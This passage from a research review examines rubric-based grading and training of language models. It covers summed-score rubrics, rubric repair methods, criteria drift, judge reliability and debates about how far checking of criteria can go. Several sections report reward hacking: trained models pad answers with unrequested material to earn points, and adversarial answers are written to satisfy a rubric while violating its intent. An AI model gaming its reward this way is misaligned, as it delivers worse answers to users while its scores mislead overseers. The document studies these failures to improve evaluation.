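| Weighted sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
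| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights made almost no difference, while every alternative to summing the points helped. But ProRubric still left the model's appropriateness far below its level before training. Points from different groups are still added together, so extra material can still raise the score.

Training on a weighted sum lowered the score on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in both dialogue and writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, naming an item usually earned no credit, because the criteria required things like a full derivation. The science model's answers still became less appropriate, because it added correct material that nobody had requested.

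### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the sum, and its abstract states that "the medical criteria are not to blame". Its own results don't support so strong a claim. In a further test, the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. These are the resulting appropriateness scores:

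| | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding a criterion while keeping the sum recovered 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 for grouping the original criteria word for word. ProRubric recovered 10.8, but its failure clauses also add requirements, so it does not test grouping alone. Both explanations seem partly right, but together the two changes recovered only 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost.

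The researchers acknowledge that the added criterion has nearly the same requirements as the consensus criteria used to measure appropriateness, so adding it may have trained the model to do well on that particular test.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence that missing criteria matter. Its system repeatedly writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, then revises the rubric to catch it. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the system adds a check for that mistake.

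The repaired rubrics still score a response by adding up its criteria with equal weights. Models trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatically written rubrics, including every comparison that controlled for length or style. This suggests that better criteria help even when they are simply added up. But the tests covered general requests, and none checked whether the medical collapse would still occur.

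The two explanations are hard to separate because each fault makes the other worse. Padding can make up for a missed decision only if no criterion penalises the padding enough, and grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion or failure clause mentions. In a good test, physicians would first write a much fuller list of criteria without seeing the ones used for evaluation. Researchers would then train four models, one for each combination of list (short or full) and scoring method (sum or groups), and other physicians would compare the answers without a rubric. If missing criteria are the main cause, the full list should prevent most of the damage even under a sum. If the sum is the main cause, the model trained on the full list with a sum would still give up the decision to earn easier points.

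### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

Both experiments rely on language models to judge quality, and those models have biases too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader and could then reliably reproduce reward hacking (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). A judge's biases could likewise mislead the people who evaluate the result of training.

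Mahmoud's judges also had less freedom than "without a rubric" suggests, because their instructions were in effect a short rubric. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. These instructions were sensible, but they made the judges likely to object to exactly what training had produced.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the choice of judge sometimes reversed the result. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. These figures exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to have favored the trained model's answers for their extra detail, despite their length.

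The medical results are better supported. Those two judges both preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the decided pairs, as did all three of Mahmoud's judges. None of these judges had supplied the training reward, so the model could not have learned their weaknesses. The consensus criteria, which physicians wrote, also favor the untrained model.

The size of the medical loss is less certain. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, but by 8.2 when a model related to the training grader did. DeepSeek's model has an agreement score of 0.62 on HealthBench's physician labels, close to the physicians' own 0.65, but it does worse on complex answers. No physicians compared the trained and untrained models' answers in either study, and that would be the most useful next step.

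### Changing the rubric during training

One way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to vary which criteria count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training program leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only at steps where that criterion is included.

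Dropping 50% of the criteria during training raised Qwen3-8B's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a science benchmark. A stronger model than the training grader assigned these scores. Quality still declined after its peak, but by less than without dropout. On ResearchQA, it fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick.

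This evidence mainly concerns grader error. The stronger model was still applying rubrics, so the experiment shows that dropout reduced undeserved credit, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion, because the shortened lists contain only criteria from the full list.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revise the rubric as the model improves. They first tested the grader by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleting the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8% of the time.

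Their system therefore has the grader check separately whether the answer contains the required content and whether it supports that content. After each stage of training, the system clarifies criteria that have proved ambiguous and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HealthBench-Hard rose from 8.83 before training to 13.02, while ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric reached 10.56.

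Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh model on the final version of the rubric, and it scored only 9.04, about 5% of the gain. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because criteria suited to the mistakes a model makes late in training may not help it at the start. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run. A different version of GRPO scored 13.28 with a fixed rubric, slightly more than MetaRubric, although MetaRubric did better in most other comparisons.

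Developers can also limit how much training changes the model by penalising departures from its original behaviour. With this penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, keeping most of the original appropriateness and about half of the gain in coverage. The same penalty hardly helped the weighted sum, which scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

Training the model to copy good answers worked even better in medicine. The answers came from a published collection in which each was the best of six according to a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six optimizes much less against a rubric than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning, which may be why the rubric's faults did less damage. But the model was copying answers from elsewhere instead of improving its own, so the comparison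 doesn't isolate the effect of weaker optimization. The model also lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on a test of graduate-level science.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory offers some support for revising objectives. They prove that a robot with an incomplete objective can keep helping if the person regularly updates the objective to include whatever matters most at that point. The robot must also change the world slowly between updates and not waste resources. The proof assumes that the person always knows which neglected attribute has become the most important. MetaRubric makes regular updates, but its revisions may only clarify existing requirements, not add new ones.

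## Who can check the criteria

The people who use a medical answer or a supply contract know some of what matters in it, and so do experts who look at it as a whole. Language models can suggest criteria that people have overlooked, and later events sometimes reveal which criteria mattered. But nobody always knows which neglected quality matters most.

### People who use the results

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that users often can't say what criteria they want until they have seen some results. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

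Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They were the first nine suitable people to answer a Twitter post. The standard task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them, without extracting hashtags.

At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs said "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to work out whether the ban on hashtags covered both. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

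Shankar and colleagues describe a problem they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't find their criteria without grading some outputs first. Sadler's markers had much the same experience when an essay had an important quality that was missing from their list of criteria.

Involving a person seems to help. In a separate test, two of the researchers labelled 100 product descriptions and judged 49 of them bad. EvalGen, using criteria that a person had chosen, produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions. A fully automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting information from doctors' calls with patients, the two systems did equally well. The systems also selected their checks in different ways, so the person's choices may not explain the whole difference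 on the product descriptions.

### Learning or overfitting

Criteria drift may be a kind of learning, in which people discover what they wanted all along, or overfitting, in which they adjust their standards to the outputs in front of them. The change to the proper noun rule fits either explanation. The original rule may have been too strict, or the two participants may have relaxed it because they saw that the model rarely met it.

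Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would not have settled even with more time, because participants were adapting them to one model's behaviour. They compare this to a court that keeps hearing new kinds of cases. They may be right, but 40-minute sessions are too short to show it, and nobody tested whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. A follow-up study could ask the same people to judge outputs from a different model without looking at their criteria, then check whether the early or the late list matched their judgements more closely.

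Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied how criteria drift in nutrition and maths teaching. Experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the request, and again after reading an answer. Experts often wrote theirs from the request alone, and concentrated on facts and preventing misconceptions. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use, while the models mostly checked whether it followed the immediate instructions.

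After seeing an answer, all three groups wrote criteria about features it contained. Experts also reacted to its errors and lay users to its gaps, but the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model may therefore build the faults of a poor answer into its criteria. A sensible precaution is to have experts list their criteria before anyone sees an answer, and to keep that list to compare with later versions.

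The main weakness of relying on users is that they may not know what to look for. The fish wholesaler would have noticed that a contract was hard to read, but probably not that it had a dangerous cap on liability. Shankar's participants were developers, who had to guess what their customers would want.

### Models that write their own criteria

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models can write criteria and then apply them. In its framework, GER-Eval, five models of the GPT-4o generation wrote between five and eight criteria for each of four datasets, which covered chat replies, answers to instructions and summaries. When GPT-4o saw only a description of the task, 86% of its distinct criteria matched one on the human evaluators' lists.

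This figure doesn't show how much of the human list the model covered, since a model that wrote the single criterion "fluent" could score 100%.

The models were fairly consistent when applying their own criteria, but they agreed less with one another. When they applied human criteria, their scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 on chat replies and answers to instructions, about 0.5 on general summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical ones. They were least reliable on the tasks that depended most on factual knowledge. Dhole and Agichtein's *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When models tried to reproduce HealthBench's rubrics, they captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria.

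Newer models can generate most of the criteria an expert would list but have trouble choosing which to keep. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write criteria for reports that lawyers prepare before a company is bought or a large contract is signed. The system searched the documents in five ways, such as going through each contractual obligation or following a name from one document to another, and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. On four tasks held out from development, these candidates covered 87.6% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics.

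Four hundred criteria are too many to grade a report against, so the system selected a subset. Its best 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. Selecting with the experts' list in view raised coverage to 81.6% with 30 criteria and to the full 87.6% with 60.

Part of this gap comes from a crude selection method. The system selected criteria that resembled many other candidates, so it tended to include near-duplicates and miss unusual criteria. But having a language model prune the list gave worse results than not pruning it. Judging which criteria are important enough to keep may be harder than thinking of ones that could matter. The result is provisional because it covers only four tasks and the same model that wrote the criteria also determined which ones matched.

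### Agreement and resistance to tricks

A reusable rubric also has to withstand answers written to exploit it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply. A shop's chatbot invents a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days for electronics. The reply sounds helpful and clear, so a grader may give it a high score.

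One study compared rubrics from six automatic methods, most of which derive criteria from people's choices between pairs of answers. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers intended to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A second model graded them, and a third, which couldn't see the grades, judged whether each high-scoring answer did violate that intent.

| Rubric source | Agreement between graders (1 is perfect) | Attacks that succeeded |
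|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Graders agreed almost equally well on the first two rubrics, but one was much easier to fool. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to fool, though its criteria applied to only 3% of requests on average in the dataset where researchers measured this. No method came first on every test.

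Repairs also tended to help with one problem at a time. Rewriting the PReMISE criteria to close loopholes reduced successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and hardly affected agreement, but it didn't help graders predict which answers people preferred. Selecting criteria that tended to favor the answers people preferred raised the accuracy of those predictions from 65.0% to 68.6%, but 43% of attacks still succeeded. The attack figures are rough, because when three people checked answers that the third model had labeled as cheating, a majority agreed with the label on only 72.7% of them.

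### When a rubric is worse than none

The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues concludes that a poor rubric can be worse than having none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They asked each of two models to choose the better of two answers, with and without criteria it had written itself.

| Criteria used | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on human preferences | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on human preferences |
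|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Criteria written from the request alone made both judges worse on both tests. On JudgeBench, the judges scored below chance, which random noise would not explain. Unless the researchers counted ties as errors, the criteria must often have favoured the wrong answer.

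Seeing sample answers helped a great deal, so models seem to have a version of Shankar's problem too. But in three of the four columns, the judge still did slightly worse than with no rubric. The rubrics beat having none in every column only after refinement, in which the model splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet and drops criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's.

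*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models' rubrics were much worse than human ones. It used 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen partly because the worse answer had misleading surface qualities. According to the survey, replacing the models' rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average, and giving the models more computation didn't close the gap.

### The case that models will soon do this well

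There are good reasons to expect rapid improvement. Much of the discouraging evidence comes from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. In Karkehabadi's study, a single request to a much newer model covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, even before the five separate searches. A model can also write, attack and revise a rubric hundreds of times, far more than a physician would agree to. And expert rubrics aren't a very high standard, since some in HealthBench and PRBench contradict themselves or count the same thing several times.

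*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best support for this view. Its system writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria, partly by writing bad answers to see what the rubric misses. It also removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. Across several fields, the resulting scores were 9% closer to those from expert rubrics than the best competing method's. A small model trained on these rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with Shen's method. The system itself needs no training, so switching to a better model should improve it.

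However, Tkachenko and colleagues say that current models can't properly judge their own rubrics, which is why the system relies on an outside signal. For each criterion, it calculates:

edge = share of strong-model answers that meet the criterion − share of weak-model answers that meet it

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The system removes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10. This works as long as the stronger model's answers are better in the relevant way. If stronger models also write longer answers, a criterion that rewards padding will have a positive edge, and the system may keep it.

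These tests measure how closely a model's criteria match experts' rubrics or people's preferences. A model would therefore lose marks for including something important that every expert had missed. Models may well match experts on these tests soon, but showing that they are better than experts would take a different kind of evidence.

### Judges of the whole product

One alternative is to ignore the criteria and judge whether the finished work is good enough. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with freelance projects that clients had paid for. An AI agent attempts each project, and its score is the share of results that judges consider at least as good as a human professional's.

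In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent can't earn this score by collecting easy points, because a result with one ruinous fault should fail even if the rest is good. But readers can't tell from the score what was wrong with the other 58.7%.

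Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, directly compared whole-product judgement with rubrics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by asking it for excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Fifty-one lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

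The comparisons came much closer to the intended order than the rubric scores did, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A comparison also took about two minutes, and scoring one version with the rubric took nearly five.

The gap between the lawyers and the rubric was much smaller on individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the intended better version 66.9% of the time, and the rubric gave it the higher score 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half). Pooling makes the gap look larger. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If these were independent, a majority would be right about 93% of the time when each judgement is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% when each is right 54.2% of the time.

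Length explains some of the remaining difference. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues repeated 300 comparisons after reversing which version was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. This correction is probably too severe, because careful legal work often needs more words, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

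Another objection, from *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, is that JudgmentBench's prompts made every aspect of the work better or worse at once. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed something lawyers could see, but weaker evidence that lawyers should stop using rubrics.

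### Formulas against expert impressions

Experts' overall impressions have a long record of doing badly. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people and formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The people did better in almost none of them. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a review of 136 studies in which formulas were on average about 10% more accurate.

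The formulas can be simple. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up the relevant facts with equal weights often beats human judgement. In one example, people's predictions of graduate students' grades correlated 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum correlated 0.60. People are inconsistent when they combine many facts, whereas a formula treats every case the same way.

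A rubric is a formula of this kind, so these results are a good reason not to let an expert's impression just overrule it. But Dawes also thought that formulas depend on people to decide which facts to include and whether each one counts for or against. The freezer checklist, for example, would combine its six items perfectly but still omit the value of the fish. The formulas in Dawes's examples included relevant facts, and he could check their predictions against later outcomes. A rubric's author usually can't confirm that the rubric includes the relevant facts or check its scores against a later outcome.

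Meehl also argued that an expert should overrule a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight if the man has just broken his leg. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

These studies also mostly involved people who weren't trying to raise their scores on the formula. Dawes's results therefore support using a summed score to compare finished work more than using one to train a model, because training can favor easy points over an important decision.

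One reasonable approach is to have experts choose the criteria and use a formula to combine them. Judging the work as a whole can then show where the formula might be missing something, especially if several experts independently dislike work that scored well.

### Later outcomes

Another check is to score some work and later see whether the scores predicted what happened to the people it was for. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, using conversations between human sales agents at a Chinese matchmaking company and parents seeking a partner for their adult child. They had a language model rate 60 conversations, 25 of which had led to a purchase, on seven qualities.

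Finding out what the parent needed and pacing (judging when to press on or pause) predicted purchases fairly well, with correlations of 0.368 and 0.354. Remembering earlier parts of the conversation had almost no relationship with purchases (0.018). The weighted total of all seven qualities had a correlation of 0.272, lower than either of the two best qualities alone. When the researchers gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, the correlation rose to 0.351, compared with 0.230 for equal weights. So Dawes's equal weights do less well when some items are irrelevant. But with only 60 conversations, these differences may be partly due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether the best qualities predicted purchases better than the total.

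Outcomes can easily mislead, as an earlier pilot by the same team shows. Across 14 conversations, some by human agents and some by an AI system, those that led to a purchase had lower average scores, which made the rubric seem to reward bad salesmanship. But every purchase came from a human agent, and the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales. Among the human agents alone, the conversations that led to purchases scored higher.

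The larger study has a possible confounder too. A parent who has already decided to buy may talk more openly about what the family needs, which would raise the agent's score even if the agent did nothing better. Law has a similar problem, because an excellent brief can lose when the facts are bad. Random assignment would solve this, but it can require many clients. Suppose 5% of clients suffer a serious loss under one rubric and 4% under another. A trial would need about 6,700 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

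Waiting for outcomes is also a problem because the developer may replace the AI system before they arrive. The foundations at Robin Rigg were supposed to last 20 years, while few AI systems stay in use for even two. Lessons about the criteria may still apply to the system's successor.

It also matters whose outcome someone measures. Chen and colleagues measured the company's sales, not whether anyone found a partner or whether the parents were glad they had paid. They describe the parents as vulnerable people making financial decisions under emotional pressure. An AI system trained on a rubric adjusted to predict purchases could learn to exploit that pressure. The medical dispute over guidelines and outcomes is also partly about which outcome to measure, since a laboratory result is easier to measure than whether patients live longer.

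### Checking one rubric

The following procedure applies these methods to the freezer checklist, using invented numbers. Suppose a law firm uses the checklist's six items to grade supply contracts that AI systems drafted.

1. The firm collects 120 drafts by several AI systems, along with each client's accounts and insurance policies. It locks 40 of the drafts away.
2. Before seeing any drafts, a few lawyers and clients write down what a good contract should do. A language model suggests further criteria from the documents, and the lawyers choose among them.
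3. Other lawyers read all 120 drafts with the client's papers but without the checklist. They say whether they would let the client sign, and why. The firm locks away their answers for the 40 reserved drafts too.
4. A language model grades the other 80 drafts against the checklist, and a lawyer corrects any wrong verdicts so that grader error doesn't confuse the comparison.

The fourth step can also reveal faults in the criteria. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had four planners grade 190 verdicts to check its grader. The final version, which followed that study, restored one criterion, reworded five and corrected the direction of thirteen negative ones.

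The firm then compares the checklist with the lawyers' decisions on the 80 drafts:

| | Lawyers would let the client sign | Lawyers would not |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all six items | 42 | 18 |
| Misses at least one item | 6 | 14 |

The criteria and the lawyers agree on 56 of the 80 drafts, or 70%. The most useful drafts are the 18 that met the criteria but that the lawyers objected to. In 11 of them, the liability cap was far below what the client could lose without insurance, and in the other seven the supplier could raise its price at will. The remaining six drafts failed the criteria because their response time was slightly over the limit, which the lawyers thought harmless.

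The firm adds items about uninsured losses and price rises, and relaxes the one about response times. It then asks a language model to write contracts that meet every item but would still hurt the client. One has a cap of £1 million but excludes spoiled stock from the supplier's liability, so the firm rewrites the new item to cover exclusions too.

The firm now unlocks the 40 reserved drafts for the first time. The old checklist agrees with the lawyers on 28 of them and the new one on 34. The new checklist corrects eight of the old one's mistakes and makes two new ones. If the two checklists were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the firm should test more drafts before relying on it. If the new checklist had done better on the first 80 drafts but no better on these 40, that would suggest it was overfitted to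 the first 80.

Outcomes are harder to get, because clients won't sign contracts that their lawyers reject, and freezers rarely fail. The firm could start by taking ten-year-old supply contracts from its archive, removing anything that reveals how they turned out, and grading them with both checklists. It could then look up which clients later lost money and check whether the new checklist would have flagged more of their contracts than the old one, without also flagging many more that caused no trouble.

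## Whether the checking ever ends

The law firm tested its freezer checklist by comparing it with the decisions of lawyers who had read the drafts. But the lawyers could be wrong too. If the firm checks them against another standard, it needs a reason to trust that standard, and it isn't obvious where the checking ends.

### A rubric for rubrics

Teachers have the same difficulty when they review their own rubrics. Syracuse University recommends that they use a checklist by Stevens and Levi, who wrote a textbook on rubrics. Its 25 yes-or-no questions include whether each dimension of the rubric covers "important parts" of the student's performance, whether the dimensions are clear, and whether the number of levels is reasonable.

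Suppose two teachers review an essay rubric using a checklist that includes the question "Does the rubric cover everything important?" The rubric has no criterion about sources. One teacher thinks using sources well is an important part of any essay, so she answers "no". The other sees the essay as an exercise in argument and answers "yes". They could write criteria for what counts as important, but then they would have to agree on those.

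The checklist has faults of its own. "Yes" is the good answer to almost every question, but it is the bad answer to the question of whether the rubric rewards or penalises students for unrelated skills they haven't been taught. A reviewer who just counted the yeses would credit the rubric for that fault. Another question covers both whether the descriptions are clear and whether they differ from each other, so it bundles two criteria into one.

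The general argument has four premises:

1. A score is a reason to believe something about the work only if there is reason to trust the criteria.
2. There is reason to trust the criteria only if someone has checked them.
3. Every check relies on some further standard.
4. A check is worth something only if there is reason to trust that standard, which means that someone must have checked it too.

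If all four are true, nobody can have good reason to trust any score, because that would take an endless series of checks.

The second and fourth premises are too strong. A lawyer who sees that one broken freezer would bankrupt her client can reasonably rely on that judgement without having someone certify it first. Finding a fault in criteria is also easier than proving them right. One contract that meets all six items and ruins the client shows that the checklist is inadequate, even if nobody can fully describe a good contract. The argument establishes only the weaker conclusion that no number of checks can guarantee that the criteria are right.

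### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers call a similar puzzle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and credits its place in modern philosophy mainly to Roderick Chisholm, who published a lecture on it in 1973.

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) compares our beliefs to a pile of apples. Anyone can sort good apples from bad ones, because we already know how a bad one looks and tastes. To sort beliefs, we need a method, but to check whether the method picks out the good beliefs, we must already know which ones are good. Contracts raise the same problem, because we need the right criteria to recognise a good contract, but we can't tell whether the criteria are right without already knowing some good contracts.

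In one of the three responses Chisholm describes, people he calls methodists start with a criterion and use it to judge cases. He objects that the choice of criterion is arbitrary and that it may reject good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume, for example, held that knowledge must come from sense experience, which implied that nobody can know whether trees or houses exist.

Particularists start with cases they are sure of and work out criteria from those. Chisholm preferred this approach, but it starts from assumptions that a methodist or a sceptic can refuse to grant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Amico complained that Chisholm gave no independent reason for choosing particularism.

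Sceptics conclude that nobody can answer either question, because each needs an answer to the other. But this conclusion too rests on an assumption, that neither question can be answered independently. Chisholm accepted that all three responses beg the question, and later wrote that the problem has no solution. He favoured particularism because it at least allows some progress.

He also suggested trusting our senses and memory unless we have reason to doubt them on that occasion, such as having been drugged. Similarly, a firm could accept a lawyer's judgement of a contract unless it learned that she also worked for the supplier.

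Particularism seems the most sensible starting point for checking a rubric, at least when the cases are extreme. A strict methodist would have kept the 7% blood-sugar target for patients like those in the ACCORD trial, despite the extra deaths. Giving up the target is more reasonable. But particularism helps less with close cases, on which competent people often disagree. A few obvious failures can rule out a bad rubric without showing which of two decent ones is better.

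### Adjusting rules and judgements together

Another response is to start with both rules and cases, and to treat neither as final. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in light of relevant argument and theory. Rawls wanted to begin with considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer.

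The law firm did part of this when it relaxed the item about response times to fit its lawyers' judgement. Sometimes the judgement should change instead. If the lawyers had rejected a two-page contract that gave the client every protection, they might have realised that they were reacting to its length.

In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, people make small changes until their principles fit their initial judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and findings from other fields. This stops the regress because each belief is supported by how well the whole set fits together, so no single belief has to support all the others.

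Critics reply that prejudices can also be consistent with one another. For example, lawyers who have always worked for suppliers may regard a low liability cap as normal. If a new checklist item about uninsured losses fails contracts they consider fine, they might delete it. Their checklist and judgements would then agree perfectly, but they could still approve a contract under which an uninsured loss bankrupts their next client, a wholesaler.

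Defenders can reply that this firm used only the narrow version, and that the wide version would require its lawyers to consider how often freezers fail and what customers say about the caps. That reply is good in principle, but people don't always reason that well. In one study, the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

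The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed, as a further safeguard, that background theories should rest partly on judgements other than the ones they are supposed to support. By this standard, the law firm's test on its 40 reserved drafts was limited. It showed that the new checklist agreed better with the same group of lawyers, so it couldn't reveal a prejudice they all shared. The ten-year-old contracts would be a better test for such a prejudice, because whether a client lost money doesn't depend on the lawyers' opinions.

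Peter Singer made a different complaint, that the method is "close to vacuous" because its defenders can absorb any criticism into it. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this but points out that the method still rules out declaring one class of judgements justified in advance. For a medical rubric, that would mean that both the physicians' criteria and the patients' ratings were open to revision.

### How evaluators stop

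Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, accepts that whoever checks an evaluation needs checking too, but denies that this goes on forever, partly because money runs out. If a programme costs $100,000, he suggests, the evaluation might cost $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000, and whoever checks the meta-evaluation gets a good dinner. If each level costs a tenth of the one before, the evaluation and all the checks on it together cost no more than about $11,111, however many levels there are.

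This shows the effort of checking stays limited, but the errors may not shrink in the same way. If every checker in the series assumes a contract's liability cap is someone else's responsibility, the tenth check will miss it just as the first did.

Scriven's advice on choosing a checker deals with this better than his arithmetic does. He recommends a "smart enemy", or at least a tough rival, who will want to find faults and probably starts from different assumptions. The checker should look at the basic assumptions before the details, and spend half the time thinking about what the evaluation leaves out. For example, if the US Department of Defense evaluates how its forces conducted an invasion, a checker should expect the evaluation to consider whether the forces should have been there at all, or to justify leaving that question out.

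Scriven also developed goal-free evaluation, in which evaluators look for a programme's effects without knowing its goals. Youker (2024), in *Scriven’s Goal-Free Evaluation*, explains that the idea came from consumer magazines, whose testers don't ask a manufacturer what a product is meant to do. Youker's version has four steps:

1. Choose which effects to examine without referring to the goals.
2. Find out what happened.
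3. Decide whether the programme caused it.
4. Judge how good or bad the effects are.

Evaluating a system without seeing its rubric is useful for finding missing criteria. For example, an evaluator of a medical chatbot might notice that users had stopped going to their screening appointments, even though no criterion mentioned screening.

However, the fourth step still needs a standard. Scriven compared the effects with the needs of the people affected, although he admitted that assessing needs is often the weakest part of an evaluation. Youker leaves needs out, as did the political scientist Evert Vedung, who thought discussing them wasted time. Omitting needs makes the work quicker, but the evaluator then has no stated basis for calling an effect good. Youker also reports that most evaluators he has met regard the whole approach as rhetoric.

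The profession's formal answer is in the JCSEE's *Program Evaluation Standards*. The JCSEE, a joint committee of American and Canadian professional associations, consulted more than 400 people for the third edition, published in 2010. Three of the 30 standards concern accountability. Under those three, evaluators should document their purposes, methods and results, and examine their own work against "these and other applicable standards". They and their clients should also encourage outsiders to examine the work in the same way.

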